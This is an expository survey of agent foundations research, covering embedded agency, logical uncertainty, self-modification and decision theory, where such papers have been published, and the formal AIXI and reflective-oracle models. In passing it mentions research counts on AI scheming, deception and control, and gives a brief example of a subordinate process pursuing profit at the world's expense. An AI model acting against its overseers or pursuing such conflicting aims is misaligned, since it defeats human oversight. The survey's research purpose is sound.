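# Agent foundations research and its absence from machine learning venues

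## What agent foundations studies and what machine learning venues publish

Agent foundations is formal and conceptual research on what agents are and how an ideal one would reason, choose and change itself. An agent is anything that picks actions to bring about some outcome, such as a person, a chess program or perhaps a company. The work consists mostly of definitions, theorems and thought experiments, and many researchers in the field hope it will help others build very capable AI systems that behave as intended. Nearly all such systems today are built with machine learning, in which a program improves by training on data. Very little agent foundations research appears at the main machine learning conferences. Most of it appears in philosophy, logic and theoretical computer science, in small workshops and on online forums.

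### Four problems

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are physically part of the world they reason about, and smaller than it. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) introduces the subject with two characters. Alexei plays a video game using a screen and buttons, and can hold the whole game in his head. He never has to think about his own brain, because it is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to affect. She cannot hold a complete model of it, because it is bigger than she is and the model would have to include her own decisions. Standard theories of rational choice mostly describe agents like Alexei, but people and robots are in Emmy's position.

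Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about claims that follow from what one knows but that one has not yet computed or proved. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate it with a box that has one input chute and two output chutes. A ball dropped into the box passes through a complicated machine and leaves by one of the output chutes. Someone who has never seen the machine is unsure which one because they lack information about how it works. An engineer with the complete plans may be just as unsure, because working through them would take a week. Standard probability theory does not cover the engineer's case, since it assumes that anyone who knows the plans also knows everything that follows from them.

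An agent has reflective stability if, when able to rewrite itself, it would keep its goals and its way of reasoning. A program that improves its own code has to evaluate a more intelligent successor at every revision. It cannot check each decision the successor will make, because, as Soares and Fallenstein argue, a successor whose decisions it could work out in advance would not be more intelligent. It therefore has to judge the successor's goals and methods in general terms, and rely on the successor to choose the version after that equally well.

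Decision theory studies which choice is best, given what an agent believes and wants. This becomes hard to determine when the outcome depends on a prediction of the agent's choice or on what a copy of the agent does. Exact copies are common for software, though none exist of people. For example, suppose two prisoners sit in separate rooms, and each may betray the other or keep silent. Each does better by betraying, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep silent than if both betray. If the second prisoner is an exact copy of the first and is certain to reach the same decision, the fact that neither choice can affect the other is a reason to betray, but the fact that the choices will match is a reason to keep silent. Soares and Fallenstein hold that the usual causal reasoning goes wrong here. Demski and Garrabrant call such cases contentious, and philosophers have argued over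 a related puzzle since Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

The four problems overlap. Emmy's decisions are hard to analyse partly because she is made of the same material as the things she is deciding about, and an agent that reasons about its successor is reasoning about a computation it cannot finish. Demski and Garrabrant therefore call all four problems "embedded agency". The term is also used more narrowly for only one of them, the difficulty of modelling a world that contains the modeller.

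### Where the name came from

The agenda began at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit called the Singularity Institute until January 2013. MIRI (2013) wrote at the time that it liked the new name partly because it reflected a shift toward more technical research. Three months later, MIRI (2013) announced a strategy for the year with less public outreach and more mathematics. It had already given up its two other activities. A separate organisation had taken over its rationality training, and Singularity University had acquired its annual summit.

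MIRI explained its choice of mathematics by arguing that essays on the strategy of AI risk had trouble getting academic "traction" because they were speculative and rested on assumptions that other researchers might not share. It thought a clearly stated mathematical problem could interest any mathematician with the right background, whether or not that person cared about AI risk. As evidence, it reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, had commented on one of its draft results within hours of the draft appearing on MIRI's blog. MIRI planned a series of small workshops for 2013; the first, in November 2012, had four participants and the second had twelve. It sought academic attention from mathematicians, and its appeal for help asked readers to send "smart, productive mathematicians" its way.

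In December 2014 MIRI released the technical agenda by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein. Four of its six topics correspond closely to the problems above: realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty, and "Vingean reflection", which is reasoning about agents smarter than oneself and is named after the writer Vernor Vinge. The other two were how to build a system that accepts correction and how a system could learn what people value. Soares and Fallenstein had no designs for smarter-than-human machines to examine, so they looked for questions that almost any sufficiently advanced system would raise. They compared the task to computer chess. A program can't in practice search the tree of possible moves to the end of the game, but they thought it would be hard to justify confidence in any practical shortcut without first having the idea of the tree.

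They also preferred "uncrowded" problems, which few people were working on and which ordinary AI research might not solve along the way. They left out program verification, the mathematical checking of software, because an active community was already working on it, although they thought it crucial. Some of the distance from mainstream research was therefore deliberate. This doesn't explain the publication record, because neglected problems can make good conference papers and novelty is among the qualities reviewers look for.

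MIRI adopted the name "agent foundations" partly to distinguish its existing research agenda, first titled *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, from a second agenda on machine learning. It gave this reason in a July 2016 update to *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014), which said the original paper would appear in a Springer anthology under a new title. When MIRI released the second agenda later that month, it said in *New paper* (2016) that it would spend about half of its research time on each.

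Most newcomers now first encounter the field through Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency*. They released it in 2018, partly as a series of hand-drawn pictures, and followed it with a conventional paper in early 2019. MIRI's page for it also lists a substantial revision in August 2020. *Embedded Agency* covers most of the 2014 material and adds the problem that an agent's own parts may have aims that conflict with the agent's. For example, an agent that wants to save the world may set up a subordinate process whose only aim is to make money, and that process may then propose plans that wreck the world for profit. Demski and Garrabrant worry more that a powerful search procedure could produce such subordinates by accident.

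The term has since widened. In a 2023 dialogue on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on making AI systems pursue intended goals, Nora Ammann, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel and Matt MacDermott used it for conceptual and formal work on the foundations of agency, intelligent behaviour and alignment. They distinguished this from "old-school MIRI-type" work, which has its roots in decision theory and logic. Ammann wanted more disciplines involved and closer contact with applied research. MacDermott mainly asked whether the field should keep its "idiosyncratic current form" or become more like an ordinary academic field, and Gietelink Oldenziel wondered whether the name was "cursed". More published papers qualify under a wider definition, so any measure of the field's absence from machine learning venues depends on the definition used. MIRI's work is also no longer the natural standard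 for defining the field, because MIRI turned toward policy and outreach with its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

### How a machine learning conference works

Computer scientists publish their important results largely at conferences, which referee full papers and publish them as proceedings, rather than in journals, as most sciences do. For the July 2026 meeting of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul, for example, authors had until January 28 to submit an anonymous paper of up to eight pages, with unlimited appendices. ICML gave reviewers four weeks, from February 12 to March 12, to write their reports. Authors could then reply in writing, and the reviewers conferred with an area chair (a more senior researcher who oversees a batch of papers). ICML sent out decisions at the end of April.

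Most reviewers are authors themselves. For each submission, the authors must nominate one of themselves to review, unless none of them qualifies or those who do already have other duties. Anyone with four or more submissions must serve. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues describe this in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review* as giving back for having one's own papers reviewed. According to ICML's peer review FAQ, a reviewer must have been a primary author of at least two refereed papers in "a related venue", and its examples are all in machine learning or close to it. Reviewers usually get five or six papers. They rate each one from 1 to 4 on soundness, presentation, significance and originality, then recommend acceptance or rejection on a six-point scale. For significance, they consider whether the paper advances understanding, capabilities or practice in machine learning, and whether others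 are likely to build on it.

No rule in this procedure excludes agent foundations. ICML's call for papers allows sound theoretical analysis in place of experiments and lists decision theory among its topics, though in machine learning that term usually refers to statistical decision theory, not to problems such as a prisoner's dilemma between copies of the same agent. But a submission must be of "significant interest to the machine learning community", and members of that community judge whether it is.

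Machine learning conferences publish a great many papers. ICML (2026) reports that it accepted 6,552 of 24,661 submissions to its main track, or about 27%. The conference had 20,456 in-person attendees when it opened, up from 2,429 in 2017, and general registration had sold out for the first time. Paper Copilot's *ICML 2025 Venue Overview* counts 12,107 submissions and 3,260 acceptances for the previous year, so submissions doubled while the acceptance rate hardly changed. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) has also grown, from 9,467 submissions in 2020 to 21,575 in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). A few dozen more papers would not be noticeable at conferences this large, so lack of space is not a plausible reason for agent foundations to be missing.

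Researchers put up with all this because the papers advance their careers. Luo (2025) observes that top conferences weigh heavily in academic decisions in computer science, and uses the average effort behind one paper at a leading machine learning conference as the unit for comparing 27 areas of the discipline. Departments also have a stake, because the website CSRankings ranks them by their publications at the most prestigious venues, and an article in a philosophy journal doesn't count. The site's *FAQ* explains that it uses these venues because faculty already aim to publish there.

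AI researchers also publish quickly. Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, counted more than 4.5 AI conference papers a year per AI faculty member, double the figure of a decade before and more than twice the rate in other parts of computer science. Students and industrial researchers write many of those papers, so the ratio overstates what one professor produces. But it is a fair guide to the pace doctoral students have to match, and Chen and colleagues describe the pressure on those students as immense. At this pace, spending three years on a single question about self-reference is riskier than working on a new training method.

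### Core and wider venues

How large the gap looks depends on which venues one counts. The core machine learning venues are three conferences: NeurIPS, ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Luo names the same three as the top of the field. Around them are the wider machine learning venues, which are also refereed and draw on many of the same people:

- the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), which is the most mathematical of the group
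- the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI)
- the conference on Artificial Intelligence and Statistics (AISTATS)
- the general AI conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI)
- two journals, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) and *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR)

Any such line between venues is partly a convention. ICML counts papers at UAI, AISTATS and COLT, and in both journals, as qualifying experience for its reviewers, which suggests that it regards these venues as one community. Prestige divides the venues differently. Washington State University's *CS Publication Venues*, a department's list for its own researchers, uses an asterisk to mark conferences that CSRankings counts. AAAI and the three core conferences have one, but AISTATS does not. Journal papers also appear at conferences. The NeurIPS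 (2026) journal track gives 88 journal articles a place at the conference, including 64 from TMLR and 16 from JMLR. A strict count of the core would therefore miss a theorem about logical uncertainty published in one of those journals, even though it might well be presented at NeurIPS.

ICML hosted 44 workshops in 2026. In its call for workshops, it asks that they focus more than the main conference does on new ideas, open problems and interdisciplinary areas, which is a fair description of agent foundations. But many workshops publish no proceedings, and ICML lets authors submit the same work to the main conference afterwards, as if it were unpublished. A talk at an ICML workshop shows that some machine learning researchers were willing to listen, but a hiring committee is unlikely to count it as an ICML paper.

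### Two readings of the gap

Agent foundations research may be absent from machine learning venues because it has no bearing on the systems that machine learning researchers build. Those researchers train large networks on data and measure the results. If Emmy's problems never show up in those measurements, a reviewer is right to see little significance in a paper about them, and the conferences are working as they should.

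The other explanation is that reviewers qualified by publishing in machine learning and have to ask whether colleagues will build on a paper, so they may undervalue questions that nobody around them is working on, even when the answers would matter to the systems they are building. The incentives described above would then keep the subject small whatever its merits.

Both explanations predict that this work would be absent from machine learning venues, so counting papers cannot decide between them. They differ on whether present AI systems run into the four problems and, if they do, whether a formal theory would help. A mixed answer is also possible, because Soares and Fallenstein were writing in 2014 about machines that did not yet exist, and a problem that is irrelevant to one generation of systems can become pressing for the next.

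## Where agent foundations papers have appeared

Between 2020 and 2025, ten large AI conferences accepted 69,290 papers for their main programmes, of which 37, or about one in 1,900, were on agent foundations. Silva (2026) counted them in *Whose Safety?*, a study of how AI safety research treats racial harm, which required sorting the safety papers by topic. Six of the ten conferences are about language processing or ethics, where one would expect little work on agent foundations. But NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR alone accepted 40,885 papers in those years, so even if all 37 had appeared there, they would be fewer than one in a thousand.

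### How far to trust the conference count

Silva had a language model read each paper's title and abstract and classify the paper as AI safety, AI ethics, reliability, or general machine learning. The model then reread the safety and ethics papers, discarded those in which safety or ethics was only a side note, and gave each of the rest a main topic. This left 2,182 safety papers. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, accounted for 761 of them, and red-teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses, for 422. Agent foundations made up 1.7%.

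Some of the 37 papers may not be about agent foundations. Silva neither defines the topic nor lists the titles, and it is the only topic in a group called "Agent Foundations & Alignment Theory", so it may include other kinds of theoretical papers. The model may also have missed some papers. It classified learning theory as general machine learning unless safety was at least a joint aim of the paper, so it would exclude a paper proving a theorem about embedded agents at the first step if the abstract didn't mention safety. But even ten times as many papers would be only about one in 190.

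Silva writes that agent foundations "almost disappeared" as safety research turned to large language models, citing a fall in its share of safety papers from 17.6% in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. This is a little misleading because the total number of safety papers grew from 34 to 1,282. The percentages correspond to six agent foundations papers in 2020 and about eight in 2025. As a share of all accepted papers, agent foundations fell by roughly half.

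Agent foundations is also not the scarcest topic in Silva's data. The model put 14 papers under scheming and deception, 11 under testing models for dangerous capabilities, and two under AI control, the study of how to get useful work safely from a model that may be working against its overseers. Each paper got only one main topic, so some control papers are probably counted under other topics. Testing for dangerous capabilities had fewer papers than agent foundations, even though it plainly bears on present systems, since AI companies run such tests on their new models. A low count at these conferences is therefore poor evidence that a subject is irrelevant.

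Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used a larger collection of 102,329 papers from twelve venues, but its method could not have picked up much agent foundations research. They kept only papers that matched a keyword on safety or ethics, then had a language model check the matches. Their 114 safety keywords include "corrigibility" (roughly, a system's willingness to accept correction) and "shutdown problem", but no term for any of the four problems. They tested the keywords on papers drawn from the same surveys that supplied the keywords, so the test couldn't reveal topics the surveys had left out.

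The omission is still some indication of the field's standing. Roytburg and Miller trace AI safety back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, yet the terms they took from recent surveys include none for the problems MIRI worked on. The two studies also define safety research differently. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety, Silva's model put only 27% in that class. Given this difference, a count of 37 for one small part of safety research can only be approximate.

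*AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) maps peer-reviewed safety research by the terms that occur together in titles and abstracts. Its four clusters cover human and social concerns, the safe control of agents in uncertain environments, learning methods such as neural networks, and cybersecurity. The second cluster is about keeping an agent within set limits while it acts, which is different from agent foundations despite sounding similar. Such a map shows only common terms, so a field of a few dozen papers would not appear on it, however important.

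### Counts that include online forums

Counts of conference papers leave out the work that alignment researchers post elsewhere. Kirchner and colleagues observe in *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) that these researchers share ideas across several media for speed, which makes the field hard for newcomers to survey. They analyzed existing alignment research and found that the field was growing quickly, with several subfields emerging in parallel.

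Agent foundations was a small part of even this community's output in 2025. A yearly review of technical AI safety research lists 10 outputs under agent foundations for the twelve months to November 2025. It lists another four under "tiling agents", which concerns agents that build or become successors with the same goals, and six under the "learning-theoretic agenda", an attempt by the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and others to build a mathematical theory of agents. By comparison, it lists 44 for sparse coding, a single technique for finding concepts inside a network, and 33 for reverse engineering of networks.

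The reviewers scanned every alignment paper they could find on the preprint server arXiv, all posts on the Alignment Forum and a year of Twitter, and kept about 700 of more than 2,000 links. They spent only about two hours on each research agenda and say they are non-specialists in almost all of them. They also say they mostly found work that was already easy to write up, which probably undercounts agent foundations more than most fields. After publication, a researcher pointed out that three papers listed under his or her own agenda had titles that were not real, although the links worked. The figures are too imprecise to compare four outputs with six, though they are good enough to compare 20 with 77.

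Few people work on agent foundations. The review puts full-time staff at three for the learning-theoretic agenda and one to ten for tiling agents, compared with 50 to 100 for sparse coding and 100 to 200 for reverse engineering. The learning-theoretic agenda produced more per person, with six outputs from three people, than sparse coding did with 44 from at least 50. The field's small size may explain much of its absence from conferences, but it may be small because people avoid fields they can't publish in.

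The review lists about 200 interpretability outputs for the year, counting some more than once, while Silva's percentages imply that the ten conferences accepted over 400 interpretability papers in 2025. Evidently, many researchers outside the circle that the review follows write about interpretability. For agent foundations, by contrast, the review lists 20 outputs and the conferences accepted about eight papers, even though Silva's category is probably broader, which suggests that few outsiders have taken up the subject.

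### Where the best-known papers went

At least two papers on Newcomb-like problems, in which the payoff depends on a prediction or copy of the chooser, have appeared at NeurIPS. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies how methods that learn by trial and error behave in such problems. *Similarity-Based Cooperative Equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies players who find out how similar they are before they choose. Both papers are about agents that learn, so they are easy to recognise as machine learning.

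Among the wider machine learning venues, UAI published *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), about agents that have to model one another. COLT published *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* by Appel and Kosoy (2025), which belongs to the learning-theoretic agenda and allows for a world that the learner cannot describe exactly. Searching the titles of accepted papers for terms such as "embedded agency", "logical induction" or "Newcomb" would find the paper by Bell and colleagues but miss the other three. A venue may therefore have published these ideas under other names even if such a search finds nothing.

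Work on logical uncertainty has appeared mainly at TARK (Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge), a biennial conference for computer scientists, economists and philosophers. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues released *Logical Induction* online in 2016, at well over 100 pages, and presented a short version at TARK in 2017. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer presented *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* there in 2023. It concerns agents that cannot work out everything their beliefs imply.

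The early papers on embedded and self-modifying agents mostly went to the AGI conference, a small annual meeting on artificial general intelligence. Orseau and Ring (2012) published *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* there, which studies agents whose environment can alter them. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) followed with *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. *Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) adapted two idealised models of learning and action to a world containing other reasoners of the same kind.

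Other results appeared in logic venues. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) published *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, on getting a proof-checking program to reason about its own logic, at the conference on Interactive Theorem Proving (ITP). Critch (2019) published *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*, on programs that can read each other's code before deciding whether to cooperate, in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic*.

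Philosophy journals have published agent foundations work on decision theory. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*, and *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) appeared in the *Philosophical Quarterly*. Both papers contributed to a debate that philosophers had been having for half a century, whereas there is no comparable debate about tiling agents.

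Some of the field's central texts appeared online before any conference or journal published them. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013), which sets out the problem of trusting a successor, was a MIRI report. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) came out as a preprint, and *Embedded Agency* also appeared online first.

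| Problem | Paper | Where it appeared | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded agency | Orseau and Ring | AGI conference | 2012 |
| Embedded agency | Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor | AGI conference | 2015 |
| Embedded agency | Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein | UAI | 2016 |
| Embedded agency | Demski and Garrabrant | Forum posts, then preprint | 2018–2019 |
| Embedded agency | Appel and Kosoy | COLT | 2025 |
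| Logical uncertainty | Garrabrant and colleagues | Preprint; short version at TARK | 2016; 2017 |
| Logical uncertainty | Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer | TARK | 2023 |
| Reflective stability | Yudkowsky and Herreshoff | MIRI report | 2013 |
| Reflective stability | Fallenstein and Soares | AGI conference | 2014 |
| Reflective stability | Fallenstein and Kumar | ITP | 2015 |
| Decision theory | Yudkowsky and Soares | Preprint | 2017 |
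| Decision theory | Critch | *Journal of Symbolic Logic* | 2019 |
| Decision theory | Levinstein and Soares | *Journal of Philosophy* | 2020 |
| Decision theory | Bell and colleagues | NeurIPS | 2021 |
| Decision theory | Oesterheld and Conitzer | *Philosophical Quarterly* | 2021 |
| Decision theory | Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues | NeurIPS | 2023 |

This is a selection of prominent papers, so its proportions don't measure the field, but it shows how much a conference count leaves out. Only the two NeurIPS papers fall within the ten conferences and six years Silva covered. Most of the others were also peer reviewed, at venues for logicians, philosophers or theoretical computer scientists. The four papers at machine learning venues all concern embedded agency or decision theory. None concerns logical uncertainty or reflective stability, the problems closest to mathematical logic.

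### Small meetings

Since 2024 the field has also had its own gatherings. In *Announcing*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications for Agent Foundations 2026, the third conference in its series, to be held at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from March 2 to 6, 2026. They planned for about 35 people, whereas ICML had more than 20,000 a few months later. Iliad, a group that runs events on the mathematics of AI alignment, organised the conference and listed topics including decision theory, logical induction, causality and learning theory.

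The previous year's meeting at Carnegie Mellon also lasted five days. Its announcement, *agent foundations 2025 at cmu*, lists some twenty possible topics, including embedded agency, reflective stability and several rival decision theories. The organisers "strongly" welcomed paper submissions. Attendance and meals were free, but travel and accommodation were not covered. The organisers were clearly writing for people who already knew the field, since they urged readers to "make friends across the multiverse", a joke about cooperating with agents one can never meet.

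Iliad's larger conferences cover alignment theory more broadly. The first, ILIAD, took place in Berkeley in 2024, and the second, ODYSSEY, followed there in August 2025. Iliad planned each for more than 100 people. It published proceedings after ILIAD and invited papers for a second issue to accompany ODYSSEY. Authors can therefore get comments from referees who know the subject, which they can't count on at a large machine learning conference. Silva's count excludes this work because it covers only main-track papers at ten established conferences.

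### How the answer depends on the definition

If agent foundations means the line of work that MIRI began in logic and decision theory, it has almost no presence at the core machine learning venues. The clearest examples there are a few papers on Newcomb-like problems. Important papers have also appeared at wider venues such as UAI and COLT, but the total is still very small compared with the tens of thousands of papers that machine learning researchers publish.

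A somewhat broader definition would include any theoretical paper about agents that is presented as safety research. The nearest available measure is Silva's 37 papers. Under this definition, "almost no" is still accurate as a proportion, but it means several papers a year, and a graduate student who wanted to publish this kind of work at a major conference could cite precedents.

The claim that agent foundations research is absent from machine learning venues fails under the broadest definition, which Ammann favoured in the 2023 dialogue and which includes conceptual and formal work on agency from many disciplines. In *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, presented at ICLR, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent able to cope with a wide enough range of changes must have learned a model of what causes what. Richens and other colleagues presented a related theorem at ICML the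 following year. These are general results about what any capable agent must be like, which is close to how Soares and Fallenstein described their aim in 2014. The core conferences also regularly publish game theory and causal inference, much of it by people who have never heard of agent foundations. Machine learning researchers are therefore willing to read theorems about agents, but they seldom see theorems about agents that reason about their own reasoning or are uncertain about mathematics.

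## Embedded agency: agents that are part of the world they model

The usual theory of learning agents treats the agent and its environment as two separate things that interact in a loop. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, the agent sends an action to the environment, which returns a percept consisting of an observation and a numerical reward. The agent then chooses its next action based on everything that has happened so far, aiming to collect as much reward as it can. For a program that plays a video game, the action is a button press, the observation is the next picture on the screen, and the reward might be the change in the score. Nothing else passes between player and game, so this is Alexei's position in *Embedded Agency*. The question is how much of the theory still applies when the agent is inside the game, as Emmy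 is.

### AIXI's rule for choosing an action

Marcus Hutter took this loop to its theoretical limit in 2000 with AIXI, a formal model of an agent with unlimited computing power. AIXI does not know which environment it faces, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives shorter programs more weight. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, write its choice at step t essentially as follows:

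aₜ = arg max Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ)

The letters a, e and r stand for actions, percepts and rewards, the subscripts number the steps, and m is the last step AIXI plans for. "Arg max" picks the action aₜ with the highest value. The Σ after it adds up over every percept eₜ that could follow, the next max picks the best action aₜ₊₁ given that percept, and so on until the last Σ covers the final percept eₘ. For each possible future, the rule multiplies the total reward by ξ (the Greek letter xi), which is the weight AIXI gives to seeing those percepts if it takes those actions:

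ξ(e₁…eₘ ‖ a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), over all programs p that turn the actions a₁…aₘ into the percepts e₁…eₘ

Here ℓ(p) is the length of the program in bits, so a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million. Each program has to print a percept before it reads any later action. AIXI learns by excluding from the sum any program whose output differs from the percepts it has received.

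*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) reviews the standard theorem that the agent's forecasts converge to the truth if the true environment is among its hypotheses. The prior weight the agent gives to the true environment limits its total expected error. If that weight is one in 2^100, the expected error over all time is at most 100 bits. The environment does not have to be simple or unchanging.

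### How the rule places the agent outside the world

Wyeth and Hutter call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. The formula shows this separation by placing the actions to the right of the double bar, as inputs. Every program has to account for the percepts but not the actions. Even a program that simulated the room around a robot, down to the circuits that run the robot's software, would take the robot's movements from the actions it is given as input rather than from those circuits. So no hypothesis represents the agent as producing its own actions.

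AIXI is also uncomputable, while every hypothesis it considers is an ordinary program. The exact value of ξ depends on what infinitely many programs do, including programs that run forever without printing anything, and no computer can work that out. If the environment contains a second AIXI, no program can simulate it, so the true environment is missing from the sum. The convergence theorem assumes that the true environment is among the hypotheses, which is called realizability. Two AIXIs that meet therefore have no guarantee of learning to predict each other.

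A real machine would have this problem even if it never encountered another agent as capable as itself. Appel and Kosoy (2025) observe in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any set of hypotheses that included an exact description of physical law would be intractably large, because the physical world involves far more computation than the agent can do.

Adding the missing hypotheses does not help by itself. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which two players play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each assumes that the other will cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone defects, and then defect forever. The best reply to that assumption is a strategy of the same kind, so each player's hypotheses include the other's actual strategy. But if the players also consider tit-for-tat, which copies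 the opponent's last move, the best reply is no longer among their hypotheses. Adding that reply changes what each player expects, which changes the best reply again. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that contains the best replies to itself.

AIXI's rule also assumes, by taking maxima, that the agent will still choose the best available action at every step up to m. Suppose a robot has ten more choices to make after the present one, each worth one point if it chooses well and nothing if it chooses badly. A button on its casing gives the robot one point but replaces its software with a program that always chooses badly. AIXI's rule assigns 11 points to pressing the button, one for the button and ten for the good choices assumed to follow, and 10 points to leaving it alone. Pressing it actually earns only one point.

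This failure is only partial. AIXI can consider a program in which no action earns anything after the button press, and with enough evidence for that program it would leave the button alone. It can also represent its own destruction in a limited way, as a stream of percepts that stops. But it can only treat the damage as a fact about how the world responds to commands. It can't infer the damage from knowing that a particular circuit board runs its computations, and it would get direct evidence only after pressing the button.

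### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues address the grain of truth problem using reflective oracles, which Fallenstein, Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical black box that a program can consult while it runs. Each query specifies a program T, an input and a probability p. The oracle must return 1 if T would output 1 on that input with probability greater than p, and 0 if the probability is less than p. T may consult the same oracle, so the oracle must be right about programs whose behaviour depends on its answers.

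The oracle avoids paradox because it may answer at random when the true probability is exactly p. Suppose T queries the oracle on whether T will output 1 with probability greater than one half, and then does the opposite of the answer. If the oracle returns 1, T outputs 0, and if the oracle returns 0, T outputs 1, so either fixed answer is wrong. But if the oracle returns 0 or 1 with equal chance, T outputs 1 exactly half the time, which is the case where a random answer is allowed.

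An agent can use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose it estimates that its two actions are worth 0.7 and 0.4. It constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability (0.7 − 0.4 + 1)/2, or 0.65, and asks the oracle whether that probability is more than one half. If the oracle returns 1, the agent takes the first action. The oracle can answer at random only when the two actions are worth the same, and then the choice does not matter. The agent is itself a program with access to the oracle, and its hypotheses are all the environments that such programs can produce. These include environments that contain other agents just like it, so it can model those agents without an infinite regress.

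Leike and colleagues also proved that an ordinary computer can approximate one such oracle. An algorithm produces guesses that eventually settle on a consistent set of answers, although nobody can tell at any given moment how close the guesses are. Exact AIXI cannot be approximated even in this way. Wyeth and Hutter call the reflective version an "excellent (and perhaps underappreciated)" approach partly because it can be.

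An agent can behave badly even when the truth is among its hypotheses. In another example from Leike and colleagues, two agents repeatedly play matching pennies, in which one wins if their coins match and the other wins if they differ. The first repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails and the second always plays heads, so the first wins two rounds in three. The second could do better by learning the pattern, but each agent began nearly certain that any departure from its routine would bring zero reward forever, so neither ever deviates. Leike and colleagues show that agents avoid this trap if they sometimes act on a hypothesis drawn at random according to their current beliefs. Such agents come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

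Whether the problem is now solved depends on what counts as a solution. Leike and colleagues call their result a formal and general solution, and Meulemans and colleagues agree for agents that model only their surroundings. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, write that the problem "remains open" despite the progress with reflective oracles, because they want a class of strategies that is natural as well as general. Their paper is about learners that run in a reasonable time, and reflective oracles don't help with that. Reflective AIXI can reason about agents as capable as itself, but it still needs unlimited computing power, so it is no closer to being smaller than the world it models.

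### Predicting actions and percepts together

The most direct way to bring the agent's actions into the model is to make the programs predict them too. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI. It replaces ξ, which takes the actions as given, with a single universal distribution over the sequence of actions and percepts. A program that correctly predicts the agent's latest action gains weight, so its forecasts about the rest of the world count for more.

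Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter tested it in one of the simplest possible environments, where the agent sends a 0 or a 1 and receives the same number as its reward. AIXI has no difficulty, because a short program can copy the action to the reward, and that program keeps its weight whatever the agent does. For joint AIXI, they show that some sequences of actions prevent its forecasts from ever settling on the correct reward, and the probability it gives to the whole sequence of correct rewards falls to zero.

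They also found a partial fix. The universal distribution leaves some probability unassigned at each step, to allow for programs that stop printing. Rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols to add up to one lets joint AIXI learn to predict any deterministic environment, whatever actions it takes. The copying environment is deterministic, so joint AIXI must fail there because the missing probability lies on the sequence ending, not because it expects the wrong reward. Whether rescaling also works for environments that involve chance is an open question.

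The negative result does not prove that joint AIXI fails. No computer could generate the troublesome sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter treat the actions as if an adversary had picked them. They do this because joint AIXI, like AIXI, is more powerful than its own hypotheses and so can't be one of them. But joint AIXI picks its own actions and may never produce such a sequence. Nobody knows whether it would behave well in ordinary environments.

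Other models embed the agent in its environment to a greater or lesser degree. In Orseau and Ring's most extreme model, the agent is just some of the bits in the computation that runs the universe. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2023, predicts its own future actions but keeps those predictions separate from its beliefs about the environment, so it never learns anything about the world by learning about itself.

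### A prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, remove that separation. Their agent's hypotheses are "universes", each describing the agent and its surroundings together. The agent updates its beliefs about these universes after its own actions as well as its observations. Another agent may run the same software or have come from the same training, so the first agent's actions can be evidence about what the other will do.

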